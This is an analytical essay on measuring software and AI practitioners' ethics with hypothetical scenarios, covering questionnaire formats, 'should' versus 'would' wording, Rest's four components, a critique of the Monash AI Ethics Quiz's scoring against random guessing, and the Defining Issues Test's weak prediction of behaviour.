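# Measuring AI practitioners' ethical decisions with hypothetical scenarios

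## What a scenario questionnaire asks and what it can measure

Researchers often study how software and AI practitioners handle ethical problems by describing an invented situation and asking respondents what they would do. Practitioners are people who design, build, test or manage software or AI systems for a living. The invented situation, called a scenario or vignette, is usually about a paragraph long. For example, a hiring tool turns out to rank women lower, or a client wants code that tracks people without their knowledge. Many scenarios are dilemmas, in which every available action means giving up something the respondent has reason to want. Respondents are often students, and many have never worked on AI, so their answers may not reflect what practitioners would do.

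Answers to a scenario questionnaire are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a developer who ticks "refuse" may be predicting what she would do or only showing that she knows the expected answer.

### One item and its real model

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill put 11 scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. (The ACM is the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional society in computing.) In a typical item, which they modelled on a famous lawsuit, a project deadline is close, you cannot meet it within normal working hours, and you may not take the computer out of the office. Respondents could choose to copy the data to a personal hard drive and continue developing at home, or to "Stay at work longer in order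 to continue development". They could also tick "unsure".

The lawsuit was between Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, and Uber. Anthony Levandowski, the engineer at its centre, later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. The U.S. Attorney's Office summarised what he admitted in *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* (2020). He knew that his employment agreement required him to keep Google's information confidential. In 2016, while preparing to leave Google, he downloaded thousands of project files to his own laptop. He also took an internal tracking document, intending to use it to benefit himself and Uber.

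The item includes almost none of this. The developer in the scenario has no rival employer to go to and gains nothing except meeting a deadline. If anything, a developer who takes the data home does it for the company. Respondents do not learn what the data are, whether they have signed a confidentiality agreement, whether the drive is encrypted, or whether anyone has asked for a later deadline. But they do learn that the computer must stay in the office, which is close to a hint. None of the 168 respondents reported recognising the Waymo dispute.

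Of those 168, 147 chose to stay late, but this is weaker evidence of care with company data than it looks, because respondents didn't actually have to stay. McNamara and colleagues picked most of their scenarios partly for how much nine graduate students had disagreed about them in a pilot, reasoning that nobody needs a code of ethics to make an obvious choice. They exempted the Waymo item because they wanted a high-profile case. They also concede that their scenarios omit what people have already tried and what else they could do. A respondent who would phone the client and renegotiate the deadline can only answer "unsure", which groups her with people who can't decide.

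### Why researchers use scenarios anyway

Researchers could instead ask practitioners what they have actually done. McNamara and colleagues tried this first, in two rounds of pilot interviews with three software engineering researchers each. In the first round, they asked people to recall ethical decisions they had made about software. In the second, they went through a draft of the ACM's code principle by principle to prompt them. They concluded that participants might not remember such decisions and might be uneasy discussing their own with a researcher face to face. This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the interviewees were a handful of researchers, not working developers. McNamara and colleagues then turned to Software Engineering Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They sorted 82 posts about ethical issues into six groups, wrote scenarios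 from them, and had participants answer the questionnaire remotely.

Scenarios also let an experimenter change one feature while holding the rest fixed, and ask about situations too complicated or too unethical to stage. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) gives both reasons and lists predicting actual behaviour as another benefit, a claim that needs checking for each questionnaire. Scenarios put some distance between the respondent and the person in the story, and *The Role of Social Identity in Shaping Biases Against Minorities* (2026) used them for this reason in a study of software organisations. Every scenario in that study had a victim and someone who treats the victim with bias.

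### Four ways to collect an answer

In a scored multiple-choice quiz, researchers rank the answers in advance and add up each person's points. Teo, Teoh and colleagues built such a quiz for AI practitioners in *What Would You do?*, where each question has four answers worth one to four points, from "least desirable" to "ideal". How much a person's total means depends on whether one accepts the ranking.

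An open question lets respondents answer in their own words. The clearest example comes from outside computing. In *Adaptation and Validation of a Test of Ethical Sensitivity in Teaching*, Maxwell, Boon and colleagues (2020) showed test-takers four-minute animated scenes from school life and asked them to write what they would say to the people in the scene, why, and how those people would react. A rater then checked the answers against nine features of each scene that the research team considered ethically important. The score still depends on the researchers' judgement, because they choose the features on the checklist, just as a quiz designer chooses the answer options.

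McNamara and colleagues used a forced choice under randomised conditions, in which respondents choose between fixed actions and chance decides what each one reads beforehand. All respondents read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half then read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards, and the others that it was based on the ACM's code, with a short version of the code attached. The researchers compared the two groups rather than grading individuals, and found no significant difference on any item. The artificiality of the items is less of a problem in this design because both groups face the same items. But the design only compares answers, so an effect on what people do at work would need separate evidence.

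The last format is the factorial survey, in which researchers randomly vary several features of a scenario and respondents rate the versions they see. In the 2026 study of AI disclosure, each scenario combined one of two perspectives (reader or writer), one of three purposes for the text, and one level of each of four features of how the writer had used AI. Even with only two levels per feature, that design would give 2 × 3 × 2⁴ = 96 versions. That is too many for one respondent to read, but random assignment lets researchers estimate how much each feature changes the average rating. Researchers could rebuild the Waymo item this way by varying whether the data include customers' records, whether a manager has approved copying, and whether the developer has just accepted a job elsewhere. The current item omits the new job, which made the real case a criminal matter.

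### "Should", "would" and "your colleagues"

The wording of the question matters as well as the format. A developer could consistently believe that one should stay late, that she would probably copy the data, and that half her team already does. "What should one do?" asks for a standard. "What would you do?" asks for a prediction about oneself, and answering honestly takes some imagination about being tired at nine in the evening. "What would your colleagues do?" asks for a belief about local habits. Someone who has never seen a colleague in that position may answer from her own inclinations, and the researcher cannot tell from the answer that she has. *The Role of Social Identity in Shaping Biases Against Minorities* avoids some of this guesswork with a question about memory, asking whether respondents could think of a time when something similar had happened in an organisation where they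 had worked.

The best evidence that the wording changes the answers comes from medicine, where selectors use scored scenarios called situational judgment tests. *Effects of response instructions on situational judgment test performance* compared "should do" and "would do" instructions on the same test, given to 946 medical residents, for whom the result mattered little, and 275 applicants for residency places. Scores were lower under "would do" and higher among the applicants. *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity* randomly assigned one of the instructions to each of 2,184 medical college candidates, for whom the result mattered a great deal. It did not find the difference between instructions seen in low-stakes studies. A likely explanation is that candidates who want a place treat "would do" as "should do". This is an extreme case of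 social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good.

Developers in an anonymous research survey are probably closer to the residents. Developers whose employer sets the quiz and can see their results are closer to the candidates. The first group could then answer an item with something like a forecast, while the second answers the same item by reciting company policy.

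Some instruments also mix the question of what respondents would do with the question of what they should do. McNamara and colleagues asked for a forecast by telling respondents to pick the answer that "best describes the way in which you would act". Teo and colleagues named their quiz after the "would" question, but they have users choose the answers that best fit their ethical values, and then score the choices against an ideal. A user who candidly picks what she would do loses points if it falls short of that ideal.

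### Rest's four components

Even a candid forecast covers only part of what goes into acting well. The psychologist James Rest argued in 1983 that moral behaviour takes four distinct processes, and much of the research on professional ethics still uses his list. With the deadline item as the example, they are:

1. Noticing the issue. The developer realises, with nobody pointing it out, that copying the data could affect other people or break an obligation. Researchers call this ethical sensitivity.
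2. Judging what is right. She works out that she ought not to copy it.
3. Giving it priority. She puts that conclusion ahead of the deadline, her evening and her manager's mood.
4. Carrying it out. She stays, or tells the client the work will be late, and does not give in when it gets difficult.

A failure at any point can produce the same bad outcome. Bebeau (2008), in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism*, observes that even someone with a fully formed professional identity may miss a moral problem or fail to carry out an effective response, and that others will then judge the person unethical from the behaviour. Skill in one process does not guarantee skill in another, as Pappas and Berne stress in *Engineering Capabilities for Ethical Development* (2026). Noticing the issue has to come first, but *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience* (2026) separates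 noticing from judgement and intent, because a person can see the issue but reason badly about it, or reason well but not care enough.

The four formats reach different parts of this list.

| Format | What the respondent supplies | What the answer can bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Scored multiple choice | The best of several fixed answers | Judging |
| Open question | Her own account of the situation and her reasons | Judging; also noticing, if the scenario does not name the problem |
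| Forced choice, randomised conditions | One of two actions | Judging, plus a forecast of what she would put first |
| Ratings of varied scenarios | A number for each version | Judging, or a forecast of priorities if the scale asks how likely she is to act |

Noticing is the component that questionnaires most often leave untested, because the text points out the problem. If it says that a hiring model is biased against women and asks for a response, the respondent doesn't have to notice the bias. At work, the same bias might be a slightly odd number in a table that nobody asked the developer to check. Offering a list of possible issues to tick does not solve this. Maxwell and colleagues call picking issues from a list a poor proxy for recognising them, and add: "Real-life situations do not provide such prompts." They propose a scene that contains the cues but avoids words such as "fairness"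 or "responsibility", followed by open questions. This is an improvement, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Their first question asks only what the respondent would say, but the fourth asks whose wellbeing is at stake and the fifth asks who has obligations to whom, which is a fairly strong prompt. Anyone who has agreed to take an ethics test is also already looking for an ethical problem.

A factorial survey can test indirectly whether respondents notice an ethically relevant detail. Suppose some versions of a scenario mention in passing that the training data include patient records, and other versions leave this out. If ratings differ between the two, at least some respondents noticed the detail without being prompted.

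None of the four formats measures the last component, implementation, because respondents can tick "stay late" without having to do it. In *The defining issues test and the four component model*, Bebeau reviewed research on professional education and objected that most studies measured only moral judgement, although validated methods existed for other components, including implementation. Methods that measure implementation have to make people do something. Pappas and Berne included a scenario-based performance measure when they evaluated a course with 84 engineering undergraduates, but they describe their results as indicators of ethical action, not as measures of behaviour in a professional setting.

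### Stated choices, enacted choices and two kinds of validity

A stated choice is what a respondent says she would do in a scenario. An enacted choice is what a person does when the action has real consequences for her or others. A machine learning engineer makes a stated choice when she ticks "refuse" beside a request for software that identifies protesters by their faces. She makes an enacted choice if a paying client later asks for that software and she writes it.

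An enacted choice can be as ordinary as a job application. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, and treated the job search as the first place where they act on their ethical commitments or set them aside. The survey asked which companies respondents had applied to, and then how concerned they were about issues such as military use of their work. The applications were self-reported, but they were still acts with consequences. Abdalla and colleagues argue that asking workers whether they care about ethics is not enough, partly because that commitment competes with other priorities, which a question about ethics alone leaves out.

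In psychological testing, construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is named after. Suppose a company tests its staff's "AI ethics awareness" with questions drawn from a published set of AI principles. If people who have memorised the principles do well, and people who are quick to spot harm in a real system but have never read the document do badly, the test is misnamed because its score reflects familiarity with the document. A second term, criterion validity, is the degree to which a score predicts relevant behaviour outside the test. For a scenario about a biased hiring tool, this would depend on whether developers who give better answers are also more likely to check their own models for different error rates between men and women.

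A test can measure something accurately without predicting conduct, and the reverse is also possible. A quiz might measure knowledge of AI principles very accurately but predict nothing about what people ship. Asking people whether they expect to get caught might predict their conduct fairly well, even though the question doesn't measure anything most people would call ethics.

According to Pappas and Berne, reviews across professions find that tests of moral judgement explain about 10 to 15 percent of the variance in observed moral behaviour. That corresponds to a correlation of between 0.3 and 0.4, which is useful for comparing large groups but far too weak for predicting what a particular developer will do. A short, newly written AI scenario probably predicts behaviour less well than the established tests behind that figure. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intentions,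 and they had no record of what any of their 168 respondents did with company data in a real job.

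## The AI Ethics Quiz and its scoring

The AI Ethics Quiz, by Teo and colleagues, is a scored web application that practitioners can use to test themselves. It is part of Monash University's *Enabling Ethical AI* project, which set out to design tools that bring ethics into AI development and to try them with partner organisations. The best verdict a user can get at the end is "Congratulations! You are an AI ethics expert."

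The researchers have given the quiz to 50 students and 29 practitioners. Nearly everyone in both groups earned one of the two highest verdicts. This result is less meaningful than it seems, because a person who answered at random would usually earn one of them too.

### How the team wrote the questions

Teo and colleagues, a team of six students and four supervisors, planned to try the quiz on practitioners in Australia, so they based it on the Australian government's eight AI Ethics Principles. They first planned to cover all eight but ended up with four: accountability, fairness, privacy, and human, societal and environmental well-being. They left out the rest, which include transparency and explainability, and reliability and safety, both to keep the quiz short and because they found it hard to write scenarios about them. Dropping a principle because it is awkward to write about is understandable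 in a first version, but it limits what the total score can measure, since an engineer can get full marks without answering any question written to test whether she would release an unreliable system.

The finished quiz has four scenarios and 13 questions. The team modelled two of the scenarios on real incidents and made up the other two. The four-point scale runs from "least desirable" through "bearable" and "less than ideal" to "ideal". The team settled the ranking over several rounds of discussion and revision. Users see a verdict based on their total points, but not the points themselves. They then see, for each question, the answer they picked, the ideal answer and an explanation of why it is ideal.

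It isn't entirely clear what the total is supposed to measure. Teo and colleagues mention awareness, perceptions, knowledge and the application of principles, and in their conclusion they write that the results help practitioners understand "how ethical they are". The quiz has only one total for all these different qualities.

### A question with its four answers

The same group later built a nine-question quiz on software ethics for students, using the same format. *Teaching Software Ethics to Future Software Engineers* (2023) prints every question with its ranked answers, so it shows how this kind of scoring works. One scenario was inspired by a 2022 data breach at Optus, an Australian telecoms company. The student plays a developer at a company that has suffered a similar breach, where the attackers will leak users' data unless they get a ransom, and has to choose the best course of action.

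| Answer | Label | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten the attackers with legal action | Wrong | 1 |
| Ignore the demand | Not desirable | 2 |
| Pay the ransom and secure the leaked data | Bearable | 3 |
| Seek help from the authorities | Ideal | 4 |

The top answer is easy to defend, but the order of the two middle answers is much harder to justify. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises "Never pay a ransom" in *What is ransomware?*, because paying guarantees neither the return of the files nor that the criminals will keep them private. Yet a developer who follows this advice and ignores the demand gets two points, while one who pays gets three.

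One could argue for the designers' order, because paying is at least an attempt to protect the customers, whereas ignoring the demand does nothing for them. But respondents only pick an option, so they can't argue for or against that order. The wording also favors the third answer, because "secure leaked data" implies that the payment worked. *Literature Summary* (Sullivan, Whetzel and McCloy, 2019), a guide prepared for the US Air Force on writing scenario tests, recommends one action per answer for a related reason: a respondent may agree with one half of a double answer and reject the other.

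Even the labels move around between the two quizzes. "Bearable" is worth two points in the AI Ethics Quiz and three in its sister.

### What a random guesser scores

The worst answer to each question on the AI Ethics Quiz still earns one point, so the lowest possible score is 13 out of 52, or 25%. The designers say they gave a point for wrong answers on the sister quiz to acknowledge effort and encourage people to respond. That is reasonable in a classroom, but it makes the percentages hard to interpret.

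Someone who picks answers uniformly at random gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 points per question on average, so her expected total is 13 × 2.5 = 32.5, or 62.5% of the maximum. The variance of one random answer is 1.25, because two of the four answers lie 1.5 points from the average and two lie 0.5 points from it. The standard deviation of the total is √(13 × 1.25), or about 4 points. A normal approximation then gives her chance of earning each verdict.

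| Verdict | Total out of 52 | Random guesser | The 50 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent ("an AI ethics expert") | 40–52 | 4% | 20% |
| Very good | 27–39 | 89% | 76% |
| Satisfactory | 14–26 | 7% | 4% |
| Unsatisfactory | 13 | about 1 in 67 million | 0% |

To get the lowest verdict, a user has to choose the worst answer to all 13 questions. The lowest possible score is 25%, yet Teo and colleagues mention that no student scored below that as part of their evidence that the students had a basic understanding of the principles.

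A more realistic guesser might always rule out the worst of the four answers and pick at random among the other three. She would average 3 points per question, for an average total of 39 points, or exactly 75%. That is the top of the "very good" band, and about 43% of the time she would score higher and be rated an AI ethics expert.

Subtracting the 13 free points and dividing by the remaining 39 partly fixes the problem, since the worst possible total becomes 0% and the best 100%. The random guesser then scores 50% and the one with common sense 67%, which are better baselines for the real results.

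### Fifty students

Teo and colleagues wanted to test practitioners but ran short of time, so they asked the coordinators of a software engineering research unit at Monash to post a link to the quiz on the unit's forum. Fifty students who had taken AI courses responded. Ten reached the top band, compared with about two expected if all 50 had guessed, so the group did better than chance.

The practitioners did not do much better than chance, which would give 25% "ideal" answers. The share of "ideal" answers was 35.3% for both privacy and well-being and 27.3% for accountability, with fairness in between. For accountability, the difference from chance is negligible. The percentages imply three questions on that principle and therefore 150 answers, of which 41 were ideal, while guessing would produce 37 or 38. The share of "least desirable" answers was 28.5% for fairness, 25.3% for privacy and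 20.7% for well-being, with accountability between privacy and well-being.

Together, these figures show that the students chose the ideal answer between 31% and 33% of the time and the worst answer about 24% or 25% of the time, so they avoided the worst answers no better than a guesser would. Teo and colleagues don't give the students' average total, but these shares imply that it was between about 31 and 37 points, a range that includes a guesser's 32.5.

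The students agreed with each other too often on individual questions to have been mostly guessing. On question 1, 66% of them (33 students) chose the answer that the designers had ranked last, whereas guessing would produce 12 or 13. Those 33 answers were about a fifth of all the worst answers in the quiz. On question 9, 44% chose the worst answer. On question 4, half chose the ideal one, and on question 8 only 12% chose the worst. The students' opinions matched the designers' on some questions and clashed with them on others, which is how the total could end up close to chance.

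The reason for the result on question 1 is unclear. Most of the students may share a misconception, in which case the question works as intended. The wording may also have misled them, or the designers may have ranked a defensible answer last. Teo and colleagues report the figure without discussing it. They could have checked whether the students who did well on the other 12 questions avoided the lowest-ranked answer to question 1. If the strong students chose it at least as often as the weak ones, a flawed ranking would be the more likely explanation.

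They interpret the results by principle, but go further than the data allow. They take the higher share of ideal answers on privacy and well-being to mean that students were more confident about those two principles. But they didn't ask anyone about confidence, and the questions on accountability may have been harder, or their rankings more disputable. With three or four questions per principle, it's impossible to tell whether students understand a principle badly or a couple of the questions about it were badly written.

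### Twenty-nine practitioners

A year later, Pant, Hoda and McIntosh (2024) tested the quiz on 29 practitioners at a single Australian company, in one-hour workshops described in *Raising AI Ethics Awareness through an AI Ethics Quiz for Software Practitioners*. The participants averaged 46.17 out of 52 (88.8%), with individual totals from 30 to 52. Without the 13 free points, the average is (46.17 − 13) / 39, or about 85%.

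A score of 46 is high. It is equivalent to picking the ideal answer about seven times and the second-best about six times. A random guesser would reach it less than once in a thousand attempts, and the guesser with common sense would also rarely reach it. The lowest scorer got 30 points, slightly fewer than the average guesser, but was still in the "very good" band.

The practitioners also beat the students by at least nine points on average, perhaps because they had just listened to a 20-minute talk on AI ethics. Quiz-takers have to recognise the answer that best fits a small set of principles, and hearing about such principles a few minutes earlier ought to help a great deal. Teo and colleagues mention no such talk for the students, who came to the quiz through a link on a forum. The talk is a simpler explanation than the practitioners' experience, since 18 of the 29 had no experience of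 developing AI, while all of the students had at least taken courses in it.

The sister quiz gives some support to this explanation. In *Teaching Software Ethics to Future Software Engineers*, second-year students took it a few days after an hour's lecture on professional codes of ethics. They were reminded of the lecture just before the quiz and had a graded test on the material the following week. They averaged 29.35 of 36, or 81.5%, which is 75% without the free points. That is well above the average for the first 50 students on the AI quiz. The comparison is only suggestive because the questions differ, and the lecture isn't the only thing that could raise these scores. Almost nobody would endorse several of the last-ranked answers in a classroom, such as "Leave it in and hope no one notices" for code that the company has no right to use. A student who avoided every last-ranked answer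 and guessed among the rest would average 27, only 2.35 points below the class average.

Selection could also have raised the averages. In the sister quiz, students refused to let 100 of the 347 responses be used for research. Pant and colleagues left out practitioners who dropped out before the end. It is plausible that people who found the exercise irritating or pointless were more likely to drop out or refuse, and that they would have scored lower. People who take an ethics quiz among colleagues also have some reason to choose the answer that looks good.

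Pant and colleagues could have measured how much the practitioners already knew by giving half of them the quiz before the talk. Because they all took it afterwards, the 85% mostly shows that people who have just heard about AI ethics can recognise the answers that a team of AI ethics researchers prefers. This is evidence about one of Rest's four components, judging what is right, under close to ideal conditions. It is little evidence of what the same people would have noticed or done at work before the talk.

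### Did the quiz raise awareness?

The workshops were meant to teach, and Pant and colleagues concluded that the quiz had "significantly improved" the practitioners' awareness and understanding of AI ethics. They gave everyone a questionnaire before the quiz and another after it, but the questions were different, so this was not a before-and-after measurement. Practitioners first reported how far they agreed that they were aware of AI ethics ("I am aware"), and afterwards reported whether the quiz had improved their awareness.

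An invented example shows why one can't subtract the first percentage from the second. Suppose 60% agree beforehand that they are aware, and 90% agree afterwards that the quiz improved their awareness. The 30-point difference doesn't correspond to any group of people. Someone who was well aware at the start and picked up one new idea would agree both times. Someone who knew nothing and learned a little, but not enough to call herself aware, would disagree the first time and agree the second. The same two percentages could therefore result from very different amounts of learning.

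Even a real increase would be hard to attribute to the quiz, because the group discussed the ideal answers between the quiz and the second questionnaire. Participants who felt they had learned something may have learned it from that discussion. People also tend to be polite when rating a workshop they have just spent an hour in.

*Raising AI Ethics Awareness*, a 2025 experience report from a workshop on responsible AI engineering, is a later and more careful version of the study. It claims that participants perceived the quiz as helpful. The evidence supports this claim, but it is a much less interesting result, since people can find a session helpful and be no better at ethics afterwards.

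*Teaching Software Ethics to Future Software Engineers* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It describes a 2010 study in which Berry and Berenbach tested students before and after ethics instruction that included debates and class discussions, and found no observable improvement. Of the 137 students who gave usable feedback on the sister quiz, 119 agreed that it had improved their understanding. The teaching was different, so the two results don't contradict each other. But students nearly always say yes when asked at the end of a lively class whether they learned something, whereas a before-and-after test can show that they didn't.

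Of the same 137 students, 113 agreed that the lecture had improved their understanding, compared with 119 for the quiz. Their graded test the following week would have been a better outcome measure. The researchers wanted to know how the quiz related to the test, but they couldn't match the results because they had collected the quiz answers anonymously to make the students comfortable. This was probably the right decision for the class, but it means that nobody has compared scores on either quiz with anything else the same people did, including their answers to other sets of questions.

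### Who writes the answer key

One of the 29 practitioners, P22, objected to scoring ethics against a rubric at all. Pant and colleagues reply that the designers agreed on the answers. This addresses the worry that the ranking is one person's taste, but I don't think it does much more.

The ten designers worked at the same university and talked until they had a ranking they could all accept. According to the account of the sister quiz, team members discussed their disagreements and found common ground. This process will produce agreement whether or not the question has a good answer. The designers' individual rankings from before the discussion would be more informative, but neither account of the AI quiz reports them.

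Designers of scenario tests for jobs and medical schools have worked on the same problem for decades. Sullivan and colleagues describe three ways to set a key. An empirical key rewards the answers that good performers give, which requires a record of who performs well. A theoretical key is based on a theory of what the best answer is, and tends to make that answer obvious. The usual method is a rational key, in which experts judge the answers. Test designers write more answers than they need, often seven to ten per scenario, and the experts rate each one. HumRRO, the research organisation where Sullivan and colleagues work, recommends using 10 to 12 raters with varied perspectives and choosing which answers to keep based on both the average and the spread of their ratings. The Monash key combines the theoretical and rational kinds, except that the people who judged the answers had also written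 them.

Experts judging independently often disagree, even about integrity. De Leng, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2016), in *Scoring method of a Situational Judgment Test*, studied an integrity test for medical school applicants, with ten scenarios and five possible responses to each. Sixteen people who taught professionalism to medical students rated how appropriate each response was. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which De Leng and colleagues call moderate. Since even these specialists agreed only moderately, ten people ranking 52 answers about AI separately would probably have disagreed about a fair number of them.

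De Leng and colleagues also showed that a test's internal consistency, meaning roughly how far its items rank people in the same order, depends on how it is scored. They scored the answers of 931 applicants in 28 different ways, for example by the distance between an applicant's rating and the experts' average, by the square of that distance, or by whether the two fell on the same side of the scale. Internal consistency ranged from 0.33 to 0.73, and at the lower end an applicant's total is mostly noise. The Monash team used one scoring method and didn't report internal consistency for it. They had no standard method to follow, though. In *Scoring situational judgment tests*, Bergman, Drasgow and colleagues built 11 different keys for a single test and noted that the field had not agreed on which approach is best.

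Studies differ on whether better-qualified experts would improve the scoring. *Can you crowdsource expertise?* compared expert keys with keys from online workers for three tests, in medicine, communication and the military, and found correlations of 0.88 to 0.94, which suggests that a sensible crowd is good enough. *The Role of Expertise in Scoring Situational Judgment Tests* (Martin‐Raugh, Kochert and colleagues, 2025) followed 350 people for a year and found some support for the opposite view, since a key from highly experienced experts predicted performance better than keys from novices or ordinary job-holders. The two findings are compatible, because keys that correlate at 0.9 can still differ on the few answers that matter most. The question is hard to settle for AI ethics because that would take a record of how people behave, which the Monash studies don't have.

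If P22's objection is that ethical answers have no correct ranking, adding more experts wouldn't address it. As a general claim, though, that seems too strong. Some answers are worse than others, and a rubric can reflect that. Another question in the sister quiz asks what to tell customers whose data has leaked, and it's hard to see a serious case for ranking a cover-up above telling them what was leaked and what they can do about it.

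Questions whose answers have an undisputed ranking are easy, so nearly everyone does well on them and the scores don't distinguish people. To make a question harder, the designer has to introduce a conflict, such as one between customers' privacy and their safety, and then reasonable people start to rank the answers differently. McNamara and colleagues could use such scenarios because they were comparing groups and didn't need a right answer, as a scored quiz does. Tests that score a person's reasons avoid some of this difficulty, though somebody still has to decide which reasons are good.

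Two of the rankings in the sister quiz are hard to reconcile. Dona, a junior engineer, has reused code that belongs to a former employer. The answer in which she makes minor rewrites to obscure this earns three points, one more than leaving the decision to managers. In a later question about the same code, the answer in which a colleague suggests that Dona change it until it looks different enough earns only two. The team probably ranked each set of four answers separately and didn't compare across questions, though suggesting a disguise to someone else may be worse than making one yourself. A few students complained in their feedback that the reasoning behind the ideal answers was inconsistent, and the researchers planned to add written justifications that refer to the codes of ethics.

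Written justifications would help readers challenge the scoring key. Researchers could also test it directly by giving the questions, without the points, to a dozen practitioners and ethicists from outside Monash and having each rank the answers independently. They would then stop scoring any question on which the panel disagreed. Question 1 of the AI quiz would be a sensible place to start, because two thirds of the students picked the answer ranked last.

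## Scenarios that ask for reasons or concerns

Researchers can avoid ranking a quiz's answers by leaving the choice unscored. Instead, they can ask respondents which considerations matter most in a dilemma or what worries them about an invented system, or record a team discussing made-up cases. Someone still has to interpret the results, but they contain more information than a multiple-choice answer such as "refuse".

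### How the Defining Issues Test works

The best-known test of moral reasoning is the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which James Rest published in 1974. It grew out of the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, who interviewed people about dilemmas and sorted their explanations into six stages. People in the lowest two stages reason about punishment and personal gain. Those in the middle two appeal to social approval and authority, and those in the highest two appeal to principles they would hold whatever their group believed.

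Scoring such interviews is slow. Rest replaced them with ratings and rankings that a computer could score. According to *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997), Kohlberg compared the idea to alchemy. The original test has six dilemmas, the most famous being whether Heinz should steal a drug for his dying wife. For each one, respondents say what the person in the story should do, rate the importance of 12 considerations, and rank the four most important. The main score, the P score, uses only the ranking. Considerations from Kohlberg's top two stages, called "principled", earn four points if ranked first, three if second, two if third and one if fourth, while other considerations earn none.

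Suppose someone wrote a dilemma of this kind about a developer who must decide whether to release a hiring tool that ranks women lower. A respondent might choose these four considerations (all invented here):

| Rank | Consideration | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether applicants would accept the procedure before knowing how it ranks them | Principled | 4 |
| 2 | Whether the law allows the company to use the tool | Maintaining norms | 0 |
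| 3 | Whether saving recruiters' time can justify unequal chances | Principled | 2 |
| 4 | Whether a delay would cost the developer her bonus | Personal interest | 0 |

She earns 6 out of 10 points. If she earns 3, 4, 0, 7 and 5 on the other five dilemmas, her total is 25 out of 60, for a P score of 42. That is close to the average for adults in general, which Western Sydney University's *What is the P score?* puts at about 40. She would get the same score whether she thought the developer should release the tool or hold it back.

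This partly answers the practitioner who objected to scoring ethics against a rubric, because two respondents can disagree about what to do and both score well. But a developer who puts the law first in every dilemma earns no points for it, although she may have thought hard about why companies shouldn't make up their own rules. The ranking comes from Kohlberg's theory, so anyone who rejects the theory has little reason to accept the score. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (1999), by Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, openly defends the assumption that "higher is better" in a philosophical sense.

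Someone who answers this test at random also scores fairly well. The highest possible P score is 95, because some dilemmas have fewer than four principled items. If none has more than four, 21 or 22 of the 72 items are principled, and someone who ranked items at random would score about 30 on average. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues' *DIT2* (1999) reports average P scores of 23 for ninth graders, 29 for new college students, 34 for college seniors and 54 for students in graduate and professional schools. A careless respondent would therefore score about the same as a typical new college student, so the test needs good checks for careless answers. The original checks excluded 46 of the 200 people in that study, while a newer set excluded 8.

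The same study introduced a second version of the test, with five updated dilemmas, and scored it with a newer index, N2. This index combines the ranking points with a measure of how much lower a respondent rates the simplest considerations than the principled ones. Respondents therefore get credit for rejecting bad reasons, which the P score doesn't measure.

Rest and his colleagues also objected to interviews in principle, arguing that people can report their conclusions but have poor access to how they reached them, so their explanations may only repeat a theory they have picked up. Recognising a good reason is also easier than producing one. Few people reached the top stages in Kohlberg's interviews, while principled thinking shows up much more often on the DIT. This is an advantage for detecting understanding that people can't put into words, but less clearly so for predicting what a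 developer will think of on her own in a planning meeting, where nobody gives her 12 considerations to choose from.

### Versions for engineers

According to *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Foundations among Engineering Students in China*, researchers developed tests specific to engineering because it was unclear whether general ones adequately assessed reasoning about technical dilemmas. In one of the newer general dilemmas, a father might steal food from a hoarder, a situation that has little in common with that of an engineer reviewing test results.

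Jason Borenstein and colleagues designed the Engineering and Science Issues Test, which keeps the DIT's method but uses six technical dilemmas. They gave it to students before and after ethics classes and compared them with a control group that had no explicit ethics teaching. Several stand-alone classes improved significantly more than the control group when the measure covered multiple stages of moral development. The paper version had a higher response rate than the electronic one and was more sensitive to teaching. The Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument, from Purdue University, applies the same approach to dilemmas that might come up in engineering design projects.

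Researchers have used both mainly with students, so the scores provide little direct evidence about practitioners. Higher scores after a course are also ambiguous, like the high quiz scores after a talk on AI ethics, because students may only have learned which considerations their teachers value.

Writing an AI version would not be especially hard. When Rest and colleagues replaced the original dilemmas after 25 years, they found the process "surprisingly straightforward and swift" and encouraged others to experiment. Finding out whether scores on AI dilemmas predict anything about how people build AI systems would take much longer.

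### How well the scores predict conduct

Pappas and Berne's figure of 10 to 15% of the variance in moral behaviour seems high compared with the results of two large meta-analyses. *Association between Moral Reasoning and Moral Behavior* (Wu and Liu, 2014) combined 50 studies with 16,738 participants. Moral reasoning had a correlation of 0.24 with ethical behaviour and −0.19 with immoral behaviour, or about 6% and 4% of the variance. *Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior* (Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo, 2015) covered 151 studies spanning 71 years and found correlations a little above 0.20 for altruism, real-life conduct and resistance to conformity, and a lower one for honesty.

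If reasoning and conduct both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 means that someone in the top half for reasoning has about a 58% chance of being in the top half for conduct, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The weaker result for honesty also matters because many ethical problems in software involve it, such as whether to tell a client about a fault or report a test that makes the model look worse.

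Reviewers describe these results differently. Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo call the effect "medium rather than low" and conclude that promoting moral reasoning is a sound strategy. DeTienne, Ellertson and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Development in Business Ethics*, write that moral reasoning ability predicts "surprisingly little" about behaviour. They disagree mostly about what counts as a large correlation. Either way, the correlation doesn't show whether teaching people to reason better would make them act better, since people who reason well may differ from others in many ways that a course wouldn't change.

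The evidence for the DIT itself is similar. Rest and colleagues cite a review in which 32 of 47 measures of behaviour had a statistically significant link to DIT scores. The link is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, but a count of significant results doesn't show how strong it is.

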